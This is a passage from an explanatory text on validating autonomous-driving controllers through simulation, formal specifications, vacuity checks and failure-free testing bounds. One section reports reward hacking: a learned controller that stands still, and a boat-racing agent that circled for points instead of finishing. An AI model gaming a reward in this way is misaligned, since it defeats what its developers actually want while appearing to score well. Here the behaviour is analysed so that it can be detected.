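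With a limit on the simulator's error, developers can draw conclusions about scenes they never replay. Suppose the simulated gap and the real gap never differ by more than e metres at the same moment. The smallest real gap is then at most e metres below the smallest simulated gap:

real robustness ≥ simulated robustness − e

If the simulated margin is greater than e, the real car also stops in time. The same holds for longer STL formulas if e bounds the error in each margin they combine, because they combine margins by taking minimums and maximums, which cannot make the error larger. Developers can build this into a campaign by tightening the requirement from gap > 0 to gap > e.

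Consider a car that brakes from 15 m/s (54 km/h), somewhat faster than in the braking campaign. Once the brakes are fully on, it needs a distance of

v² / (2μg)

to stop, where v is its speed, μ is the friction and g is 9.81 m/s². This is 14.3 m at a friction of 0.8 and 16.4 m at 0.7. If the simulator assumes 0.8 and the car stops 0.5 m short of the pedestrian, a real car with a friction of 0.7 will hit her at about 17 km/h. Even a friction of 0.77 is enough to use up the half metre.

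An error of 0.1 in the friction has very different effects in different scenes:

| Speed (km/h) | Simulated friction | Real friction | Extra stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 54 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

A single value of e for the whole braking campaign would have to be at least 5.2 m, which would rule out many safe scenes. Developers can rule out fewer of them by calculating e separately for different parts of the scenario space.

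Testers can also turn uncertain constants into search parameters. If they are unsure how quickly the brakes respond, they can let the search vary the delay and look for the worst case. This works only for effects that the simulator contains, so a search cannot vary headlight glare if the simulator doesn't model it.

### Errors in timing

Comparing two runs moment by moment can exaggerate the difference between them. If a real car follows the same path as the simulated one but 0.2 seconds later, their positions differ by 3 m whenever the car is travelling at 15 m/s.

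Conformance testing, which checks how closely an implementation follows its model, therefore allows for errors in both value and time. Every value in one run must have a counterpart in the other that differs by at most e and occurs at most τ seconds earlier or later. The physical run then satisfies a requirement that something always hold if the simulated run satisfies it with a margin greater than e over a time window extended by τ at each end.

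A margin in value alone is not enough to show that a clean result holds for the physical system. In the transmission benchmark, the simulated car passed even though it broke the speed limit just after the window ended. A real car that reached the same speeds slightly earlier could break the limit inside the window.

Finding e and τ is difficult because test runs give only a lower limit on each, as with the Lipschitz constant. Testers can use an optimization program to look for inputs on which the model and the physical system differ most. If it finds no large difference, they still have to judge whether it would have found one that existed, as they do after a clean falsification campaign. They have far fewer runs to judge from, because each one needs the physical system. A small error in the sensor model can also cause a large error in the gap by changing one of the controller's yes-or-no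 decisions.

### Simulated cases on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared physical runs at a California test site with simulated runs in a digital copy of part of the site. In their scenario, a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and then walks on. The car ran a January 2019 version of Apollo, an open-source driving program. A search program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating, and how long she hesitated. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 m from her.

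About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests violated this requirement. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases and repeated them in 23 track runs with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe cases all around | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the unsafe runs was a collision, which happened after Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

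One of the 15 track runs whose cases had passed in simulation was unsafe, which is the important figure for a clean campaign. The 95% confidence interval for this share is about 0.2% to 32%. That interval understates the uncertainty, because the 15 runs repeated only five cases, which the researchers had picked by hand. The sample was small because track tests are slow. About eight people spent half a day setting up and another half day on around 25 runs.

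The false pass had a simulated margin of 3.35 m, the second largest of the five safe cases. On the track, its margin was −0.56 m in one run, a near miss, and more than 3 m in the other two. A tester who ranked scenes for replay by simulated margin, smallest first, would have put this case near the bottom of the list. Its closeness to unsafe cases in the scenario space was a better warning.

Some of the differences came from the track equipment, since the crew had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings from the track. They measured the differences with the Skorokhod distance, which lines up two runs by stretching or compressing time and then gives the largest remaining mismatch, in metres or seconds.

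The average distance between the real car's path and the simulated ones was between 5 and 11, while the largest simulated margin in any of the seven cases was 3.45 m, so the transfer argument cannot guarantee any of them. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car. The simulated and real verdicts agreed much more often than one would expect from these distances, because a car can be metres away from its simulated position without being any closer to the pedestrian.

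### Experiments with small-scale cars

Model cars make it possible to compare many more runs. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a one-sixteenth-scale car, an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of both. Three neural networks had to keep the car on the track while the researchers degraded its camera images with blur, fog and other disturbances, or added patterns designed to make it steer wrongly. The researchers ran the same tests on each network in simulation and on the physical track, for a total of 642 laps.

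Of the 86 cases that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the physical car. With the misleading patterns, networks often failed in simulation but passed on the physical car. One network failed 8 of 12 simulated laps but none of the physical ones. The simulator therefore underestimated the effect of one kind of disturbance and overestimated the effect of another.

These figures may overstate the error due to the simulator. Stocco and colleagues trained a separate copy of each network for the simulator and for the physical car, so some of the 25 false passes may come from differences between the copies.

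Without disturbances, the steering commands in simulation and on the physical car were statistically indistinguishable, but the car's position on the track differed significantly. Comparing only the networks' outputs would have made the simulator look more accurate than it was.

The experiment also suggests a way to choose which passes to replay. The researchers measured each network's uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of it and seeing how much its predictions varied. Of the 42 simulated passes with above-median uncertainty, 21 failed on the physical car, compared with 4 of the other 44.

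Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the same two controllers in simulation, on a physical model car, and in two hybrid set-ups. In the first hybrid, the physical car drove but received only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, it received real sensor data with virtual objects added. One controller was a neural network that steered from camera images and was trained only on real images. The other detected obstacles with a laser-like depth sensor and planned a path around them. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

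| Controller and scenario | Physical car | Simulation | Simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor, obstacle on a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the bend, the same simulator gave false passes for one controller and false alarms for the other. Validating a simulator with one controller is therefore weak evidence that its results will be correct for another.

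Each setting had only eight runs on the bend. If the depth-sensor controller were equally likely to fail in both settings, all four of its failures there would occur in the same setting about 8% of the time. But a follow-up test supports the result. When the researchers gave this controller the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs in each setting, so the failures came from perception.

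The simulator's physics also underestimated braking distances by 12% and the radius of left turns by 45%, but these errors did not change the verdict once the controller knew where the obstacles were. A developer using this experiment to decide what to improve would have been right to start with the sensors.

Mixed reality gave the same failure counts as the physical car in all four rows. It still needs a physical car driving in real time, so it is better suited to checking selected passes than to running a whole campaign.

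### When identical runs get different verdicts

Some simulators are flaky, meaning that the same test can pass in one run and fail in the next. A scene tested in one of them may not have the single simulated verdict we have assumed so far. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes in a simulated robot, including rounding in the physics calculations, the order in which the software handles events, and variation in a neural network's response time.

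The reported frequency of flaky tests varies widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) puts it at 1% to 5% of tests. Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

Because of flakiness, a search can miss a violation even when it tries the right scene. If a scene ends in a collision in 20% of runs, a single run has an 80% chance of passing. Five runs all pass 33% of the time, and it takes 14 to bring this below 5%. But if every scene were repeated 14 times, 1,500 runs would cover only 107 scenes, so testers may prefer to repeat only those with small margins or a lot of variation.

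The 2022 study discarded flaky tests when building its dataset, but doing so in a safety campaign would be a mistake. A scene that sometimes ends in a collision is a counterexample unless someone shows that the collision is an artefact. The variation may also come from the driving software rather than the simulator. When Fremont and colleagues repeated identical simulations, the car's path changed even though the simulator was deterministic. They traced this to Apollo or its connection to the simulator, and suggested that high variation may be a sign that the driving software is too sensitive.

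The physical system varies too. In one of their cases, the smallest distance between the real car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five track runs. A single successful replay is therefore weak evidence that a simulated pass was correct.

Another approach is to run each test in more than one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) is based on the idea that a verdict is more reliable when two simulators agree. To reduce false alarms, testers can count a failure only if both simulators show it, but this discards real failures that only one can reproduce. For a clean campaign, it is safer to count a scene as passed only if it passes in both. Both simulators can still wrongly pass the same scene, for example because neither includes glare.

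### Simulators learned from data

Newer simulators learn from recordings of real traffic. Some rebuild a recorded street so that a virtual camera can move through it, and others are world models. Their images can look far more realistic than those of older simulators, but *In the Driver's Seat* reports that practitioners still find materials, reflections and objects that change shape difficult to simulate. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their review that the images are still synthetic, even if every part of them derives from real measurements.

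A learned simulator can also make a test easier without anyone noticing. If a world model lets a distant pedestrian fade out between two frames, or generates pedestrians who always step back for an approaching car, the controller will pass scenes that it might fail on the road.

Long runs seem harder to produce than short ones. In the experiment by Cui and colleagues, 174 of 180 requests for a five-second run gave a complete result, compared with 130 of 180 requests for a 7.5-second run. The braking requirement covers ten seconds, longer than either of these runs.

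Their method screens out artefacts and incomplete runs, but they did not compare the remaining runs with physical ones, so their results do not establish the rate of false passes.

### Comparing failure rates

Instead of comparing individual runs, Zhao and colleagues propose comparing how often the system fails in simulation and on the road. They estimate the probability of failure per scenario in both settings and call the simulator faithful, for a chosen tolerance ε and a small number α, if

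P(|simulated estimate − real estimate| < ε) > 1 − α

The two estimates can differ because of chance in the simulated sample, chance in the road sample, or bias in the simulator. More runs reduce the first two, but only a better simulator can reduce the bias.

They illustrate the method with invented figures, counting near misses as failures. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. The developers want 95% confidence that the simulated and real estimates of the failure rate differ by less than 2 percentage points.

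| Simulated sample | Near misses | Rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 scenarios | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| 4,000 scenarios | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| 2,000 scenarios, improved simulator | 58 | 2.9% | just over 95% |

The developers then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and get a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 3.0%. This interval applies to the simulated car. The tolerance of 2 percentage points between simulation and road is much wider, so the large number of simulations makes the estimate for the real car look more precise than it is.

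A simulator could match the overall failure rate and still produce different failures, such as too many near misses in rain and none in glare. The test also treats a simulator that is too lenient the same as one that is too harsh. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that a later version should account for the greater danger of missed hazards.

The method is weakest when there are no failures to compare. Suppose the car has no failures in 500 road scenarios and none in 2,000 simulated ones. Both estimated failure rates are zero, with zero estimated uncertainty, so the simulator passes the test for any tolerance. Yet a car that fails in 0.6% of road scenarios has about a 5% chance of completing 500 without a failure. Zhao and colleagues warn that an inaccurate simulator can pass when the road sample is small and contains no failures. They argue that developers also need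 evidence about how the simulator was built and the quality of its physical models, and should repeat the comparison as road data accumulate.

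## Whether the specification says what safety requires

Even if the real car behaves exactly as it did in simulation, the developers still need the fourth premise, that any run that satisfies the specification is safe. An error in the specification is easier to notice after a campaign that finds a counterexample than after a campaign that finds none. When a formula is too strict, the search finds a violation, and an engineer who replays the run sees the car behaving sensibly. But dangerous runs pass a formula that is too lenient, and nobody has a reason to replay them.

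A dangerous run can pass for three reasons. The formula may not mean what its author intended. The condition that triggers the requirement may never have occurred, which testers call vacuous satisfaction. Or the formula may be correct but leave out a hazard.

### Formulas that do not mean what their authors intended

Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to translate English requirements into formulas. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds a car goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote

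F[0,30] (speed > 100 → G[0,20] (speed > 100))

The arrow means "if ... then", and an if-then statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. A run therefore satisfies the formula if the car's speed is at or below 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds. If the speed stays above 100 for all 30 seconds, it is above 100 for the first 20, which also satisfies the formula. Every possible run passes, including one in which the car never moves. Replacing the arrow with "and" gives the intended requirement.

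A program can catch some errors of this kind before anyone runs a simulation. Dokhanchi and colleagues' debugging method checks whether a formula is true of every run or of none, then whether it has a redundant clause, and then whether some part of it has no effect. They applied it to 87 formulas from an earlier study, in which 30 people used a graphical tool to translate car requirements into formulas. Twenty participants were from a university and had little or no experience with requirements, and the ten from industry had some.

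| Result of the check | Formulas |
|---|---|
| True of every run or of none | 5 |
| Redundant clause | 9 |
| A part with no effect | 5 |
| No fault found | 68 |

The program flagged 22% of the formulas without any information about what they were meant to require. The other 68 formulas may still be wrong, because a formula with a mistyped speed limit, such as 180 instead of 160, passes all three checks.

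### When the condition never occurs

If-then requirements are common. Of the 29 requirements that Khandait and colleagues list for the 2026 falsification competition, 12 contain an explicit "if ... then".

Suppose the developers of the braking controller write the rule "whenever a pedestrian is detected within 20 m, brake within 0.3 s":

G[0,10] (detected distance < 20 → F[0,0.3] (brake > 0.5))

The detected distance comes from the perception network, and the brake command ranges from 0 to 1. If the network fails to detect the pedestrian, the condition never becomes true, and the run passes even if the car hits her.

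The robustness makes matters worse, because it is the larger of two values, as in the requirement on engine speed and road speed. Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo (2020), in *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification*, define "if A then B" as "not A, or B", which gives

robustness(A → B) = max(−robustness(A), robustness(B))

Suppose the network reports a distance of 100 m when it detects nobody. The table shows the values at the decisive moment in each of three runs.

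| Run | Negated condition | Consequence | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects her at 15 m, brake command reaches 0.9 | 15 − 20 = −5 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Detects her at 15 m, brake command reaches 0.3 | 15 − 20 = −5 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Never detects her and hits her | 100 − 20 = +80 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | +80 |

The collision scores 200 times as high as the run in which the car brakes properly. A search that favours low robustness will therefore move away from the scenes in which the network misses the pedestrian. In simulation, where her true distance is available, the developers can avoid this by using it instead of the detected distance.

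A vacuous pass can also have a small margin that looks like a real measurement. *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, 2019) describes an engine controller that must keep the air-to-fuel ratio within 1% of 14.7 for two seconds after the accelerator pedal jumps by more than 10 degrees. In one run the pedal jumped by 9.95 degrees, so the requirement never applied. The run still had a robustness of 0.08 because the ratio peaked at 14.767, 0.08 below the upper limit.

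One suggestion is to label each signal as an input or an output and report two numbers instead of one. Output robustness is how far the outputs could change, with the inputs fixed, before the verdict changed. It was infinite in this run because no output could have broken the requirement. Input vacuity is how far the inputs could change while the verdict still did not depend on the outputs. It was 0.05, the amount by which the pedal fell short of the threshold.

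### How many runs tested the requirement

Testers can detect this kind of vacuity by checking each run against a second formula, which states that the condition never occurs during the period in which it matters. A run that satisfies this formula did not test the requirement. Dokhanchi and colleagues applied the check to simulations of the automatic transmission.

| Requirement | Runs | Runs in which the condition never occurred |
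|---|---|---|
| No change from second gear to first and back within 2.5 s | 2,000 | 1,989 |
| No change out of first gear within 2.5 s of entering it | 2,000 | 1,994 |
| If the engine never exceeds 4,500 rpm, speed stays at or below 85 for 10 s | 307 | 97 |
| Speed reaches 80 within 10 s, and the engine then stays at or below 4,500 rpm | 2,000 | 1,996 |

Only six of 2,000 simulations triggered the requirement about leaving first gear. If 10% of the simulations that trigger a requirement violate it, six such simulations have a 47% chance of including a violation, whereas 2,000 would almost certainly include one. A report of a campaign that found no violations should therefore give the number of simulations that triggered each requirement as well as the total.

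Vacuous passes are also common in hardware verification. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes a finding by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of specifications typically pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. In their experience, such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

This kind of vacuity is a problem only when a campaign finds no counterexample. A run can violate an if-then requirement only if the condition occurs, so a counterexample is never vacuous.

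### Searching for the condition first

A search can also try to avoid vacuous runs. *Vacuity aware falsification for MTL request-response specifications* (Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that first ignores the consequence and looks for an input that makes the condition true early in the run. The method then keeps that part of the input and varies the rest to find a run that breaks the consequence.

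In their *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report* (2017), the same researchers tested the method on an engine model. The requirement limited the error in the air-to-fuel ratio between one and five seconds after a large jump in the throttle. Each method had 50 attempts of up to 100 simulations each. The table shows how many attempts found a violation.

| Search | Ordinary | Condition first |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 7 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
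| Simulated annealing | 9 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

If an engineer gives the system even odds of being safe, a clean campaign with ordinary simulated annealing raises that probability to 55%, and one with the condition-first version raises it to 70%. For random sampling, a difference of two attempts could easily be due to chance.

In a further experiment, the researchers used a single pulse as the input, designed so that it always triggered the requirement. Simulated annealing then found a violation in only 4 of 50 attempts. They concluded that the hard part of this benchmark was violating the consequence rather than triggering the condition. The pulse also gave the controller few jumps to respond to, and they noted that more frequent jumps make violations easier to find. A campaign can therefore have low detection power even when every run triggers the requirement.

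Zhang and colleagues used a similar order of priorities for conditions on the inputs, such as "the driver never presses the throttle and the brake together". If an input breaks the condition, its score depends mainly on how badly it does so. Otherwise, the score depends only on the robustness of the requirement. One version also saves time by simulating only the inputs that meet the condition. In tests on three models and 17 specifications, no approach was always best, but those with a strict order of priorities seemed better on average.

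Output robustness can also help when the choice of units keeps ordinary robustness from guiding the search. Ferrère and colleagues started a search from a pedal jump of 10.1 degrees, just above the 10-degree threshold that triggers their engine requirement. With the angle in degrees, both measures led to a violation. They then expressed the angle in revolutions, which changes the threshold to 0.028 but not the meaning of the requirement. Ordinary robustness stayed at 0.028 for all 100 simulations, while output robustness led to a violation after 88. On a larger model of a hydrogen fuel cell, neither measure led to a violation.

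### Changing the formula or the system

Another way to test a specification is to make a change that should alter the verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the specification or the monitor is faulty.

The last requirement in the transmission table shows how this works for a formula. In words, the speed must reach 80 within ten seconds, and the engine must stay at or below 4,500 rpm from then on. The formula that Dokhanchi and colleagues print beside it is

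F[0,10] (speed ≥ 80 → G[0,30] (engine ≤ 4500))

This formula has an arrow where the words call for "and", as does the respondent's formula about staying above 100. The simulated car starts from rest, so at time zero the condition is false and the if-then statement is true, which is enough to satisfy the formula in every run. The vacuity check flagged 1,996 runs, but the four in which the car reached 80 could not have failed either. Changing the engine limit from 4,500 to 0 exposes the fault, because every run still passes.

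Testers should check such changes to the formula against a whole set of runs. Dokhanchi and colleagues prove that if a run satisfies a formula containing an "or", which includes any if-then, at least one part of the formula can always be replaced by "false" without changing the verdict on that run. A part is therefore a warning sign only if replacing it leaves the verdict unchanged on every run in the set.

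Changing the system works like planting faults to estimate detection power, except that the faults should be so severe that any reasonable specification would reject them. For the braking controller, we can compare the rule about detected pedestrians with the original requirement that the gap stay above 0.

| Change to the system | Rule about detected pedestrians | Gap above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the camera, so that the network never reports anyone | Passes | Fails |
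| Send the brake command but disconnect the brakes | Passes | Fails |
| Wait 0.5 s between detection and the brake command | Fails | Fails |
| Brake hard from the start of every run, whatever the camera shows | Passes | Passes |

The first two rows show that the detection rule concerns only the link between the network's report and the command. The rule may be a useful requirement for that piece of software, but it cannot support a claim about the whole car. The last row shows a gap in both specifications, since neither requires the car to make progress.

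### How well people read formulas

Engineers usually rely on review to catch a wrong formula, which works only if the reviewers can tell what it means. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) includes a study of 20 people with STEM backgrounds who answered questions about formulas for a block-sorting robot arm after a short introduction to temporal logic. They got 65.0% of 80 answers right with standard notation. With the paper's hierarchical notation, which splits a long formula into levels, they got 86.3% right and answered faster.

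Both figures are probably too high for readers in general, because the researchers first excluded respondents who did badly. The standard notation also lacked the time windows in seconds and the numerical thresholds that STL has.

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) set a task closer to reviewing a safety requirement. Its 62 participants, some of them familiar with formal methods, read STL specifications for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid and judged whether every plan that met a specification would win the game. They were right 45% of the time on average. They did better on specifications that guaranteed a win than on those that did not, because they tended to approve what they read. They were about as confident when wrong as when right.

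Reviewers' tendency to approve formulas matters most after a clean campaign, because a formula that is too lenient produces no counterexample to expose the mistake. People may find it easier to judge runs than formulas, so testers can show reviewers a few runs that barely pass and a few that barely fail, and ask whether the car did what they wanted.

### Formulas drafted by language models

Language models can draft formulas from English sentences. *NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on sentences and formulas in which placeholders stood for details such as "speed above 100", and reported an accuracy above 95%, measured as agreement with a reference formula. That measure is not very informative for sentences that have more than one reasonable translation. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) left more of the decision to the user, with a tool that shows which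 phrase of the sentence led to which part of the formula and lets the user correct one part without rewriting the rest. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but their translation of an ambiguous sentence is still a guess.

"Brake within 0.3 s" could mean that the car must start to brake within 0.3 s or that it must reach full braking by then. A developer can ask for several drafts of the specification, evaluate them all on the same recorded runs, and look at any run where they give different results. A run in which braking starts after 0.2 s and reaches full force after 0.5 s would satisfy the first reading but violate the second, and the developer can then decide which one was intended.

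Comparing the drafts will not reveal a mistake they all share. Asking the same model to translate its formula back into English can also miss a mistake, because the model may repeat the original sentence instead of describing the formula. The checks for tautologies and vacuity work equally well on drafts from a language model, because they do not depend on who wrote the formula.

### Correct formulas that leave out a hazard

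The requirement that the gap stay above 0 m is correct and non-vacuous, but it covers only the distance to one pedestrian. In some scenes, runs with higher robustness are more dangerous.

Suppose the car is travelling at 40 km/h on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8. The pedestrian is 60 m ahead, and another car follows 15 m behind at the same speed. The controller recognises the pedestrian after 0.5 s. The driver behind takes 1.5 s to react to the car's braking and can then brake as hard as the road allows. We can compare full braking with gentle braking at 1.5 m/s².

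| Braking | Robustness (m) | What happens behind |
|---|---|---|
| Full | +46.6 | The following car hits at about 18 km/h |
| Gentle | +13.3 | The following driver has room to stop |

The full-braking run rates much better than the gentle run under the specification, so a search for low robustness would focus more on the gentle one.

No logical check can find this omission, because the formula has no logical flaw. Developers have to find it another way, for example by reading accident records, doing a hazard analysis, or watching a sample of the runs that passed. Once they know about the hazard, they can add the requirement that the gap to the following car also stays above 0. But the braking campaign's scenario space contains no following car, so they have to add one there too. Otherwise every run will satisfy the new requirement without testing it.

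### Controllers that satisfy only the letter

A human engineer designing a braking controller knows that the car is supposed to reach a destination, but a controller that learns by trial and error is optimized only for the reward its developers programmed, which is a proxy for what they want.

Suppose a car earns 5 points for each completed trip and loses 1,000 for each collision. Halfway through training, it collides on one trip in 100. Its average score per trip is then

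0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1000 = −5.05

A car that never moves scores 0. Driving scores higher only if the car collides on fewer than about one trip in 200, and a controller that has learned to stand still doesn't get the practice it would need to collide that rarely.

Proxies can go wrong in more elaborate ways. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Clark and Amodei described a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, while the boat caught fire and crashed into others. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

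A clean campaign may not reveal such behaviour. The controller that brakes hard from the start of every braking run needs at most 15.7 m to stop, and the pedestrian is always at least 25 m away. It therefore satisfies the requirement everywhere in the scenario space, with a margin of at least 9.3 m. By that measure it is better than the controller that detects pedestrians, which hit one in run 4.

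Developers therefore add liveness requirements, which demand that something good happens. The competition's pacemaker benchmark, as Khandait and colleagues specify it, has one of each kind:

G[0,10] (paces ≤ 15) and F[0,10] (paces ≥ 8)

A pacemaker that never fires satisfies the upper limit but violates the second clause. The ten-second deadline is what allows a campaign to test that clause. (Strictly speaking, it turns the clause into a safety property, though engineers often still call it liveness.)

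For the braking controller, a suitable requirement is that whenever the lane is clear, the car must be moving at more than 5 km/h within five seconds. This rejects the car that stops and stays stopped. But it is another if-then requirement, so testers have to count the runs in which the lane clears. A controller could also satisfy it by creeping forward at 6 km/h for a moment every five seconds.

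Some developers train the controller using the robustness of the specification as the reward. The controller then gets higher scores by exploiting whatever the formula leaves out, and a campaign that uses the same formula will not detect the exploitation. Developers can guard against this by including a few requirements in the campaign that were not used in training, such as limits on unnecessary braking or total travel time.

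## What failure-free random tests say about the probability of failure

To turn a clean result into a limit on how often a system fails, developers have to draw each test independently from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations the system meets in use. Engineers call this operational testing. If 8% of real crossings happen in the dark on a slippery road, for example, about 8% of the tests should too.

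### The 3/n bound

Suppose the braking controller fails on a share p of all crossings. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If this is below 0.05 for some value of p, a clean result would have been unlikely, and a statistician excludes that value at 95% confidence. The values that remain satisfy

(1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≥ ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is at most about 3/n. After 3,000 clean crossings, the developers can exclude, at 95% confidence, any failure probability above about one in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

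The bound still allows many failures. If cars with this controller meet 100,000 pedestrians a day, a failure probability just under the bound means almost 100 failures a day. The 250,000 failure-free F-16 simulations limited the share of failing angles in the tested range to about 12 in a million, and a smaller share did fail.

The 95% confidence level describes how rarely a controller that fails on one crossing in 1,000 would pass 3,000 tests, not the probability that the car is safe. Suppose every controller a company builds fails at that rate. About 5% of them will still pass, and each of these will come with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one crossing in 1,000, but the probability that this is true of any of them is zero.

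### Very low failure rates

For a system that runs continuously, the same reasoning applies to λ, the failure rate per hour. The probability of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the bound becomes 3/t. To show that λ is at most 10⁻⁹, testers need about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

In 1993, two papers argued that no method then available could get around this. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

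The first of two possible shortcuts is a reliability growth model, which fits a trend to the failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs, then extrapolates it. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes, but by then failures would be so rare that finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

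The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Each version would need only 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. Butler and Finelli objected that experiments with such programs had cast doubt on independence, and that confirming it at these rates would take as much testing as the shortcut was supposed to save.

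They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely in service but can be tested quickly. A program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of a million. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to them.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also considered models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They accepted that combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one kind alone, but found the gain too small to validate ultrahigh dependability in complex software.

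Neither paper shows that such systems are unreliable. A system may well fail less than once in a billion hours even if no one can demonstrate it by testing. Many targets are also less extreme. Showing that a reactor's shutdown system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000 takes about 30,000 test demands without a failure, which is feasible. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that putting a number on software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. He worries that developers who merely follow a standard will not try, and so will miss chances to reduce risk.

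A more recent reply is that cheap computing lets developers run the tests in simulation. A million simulators running at real-time speed would complete 3 × 10⁹ hours in about four months, but the resulting bound would apply only to the simulated system. To apply it to the real system, developers would have to show that the simulator misses real failures less than about once in a billion hours, and they cannot show that without physical tests on the same scale.

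### How many miles a self-driving car needs

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the bound to self-driving cars in 2016. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) reports the RAND figures. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

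Perfect records become unlikely over longer distances, and small improvements are harder to demonstrate. A car whose true fatality rate was 20% below that of human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles to show it was better, with about 43 deaths over that distance.

A commercial fleet can drive much further than a test fleet. If 5,000 robotaxis each covered 200 miles a day, they would complete 275 million miles in nine months. But the cars would already be carrying passengers, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to put them on the road. Simulation can also accumulate miles much faster than a test fleet. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) noted in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Those simulated miles could support a fatality bound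 only if they were free of fatal events, matched real traffic and came from a faithful simulator.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation doesn't use anything known about the car before it starts to drive. Bayes' rule can use such knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify one. When the data contain no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the details of the prior, including any chosen only to simplify the mathematics.

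In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend. Many priors fit these beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. Her confidence is then at least that high, whichever of these priors is right.

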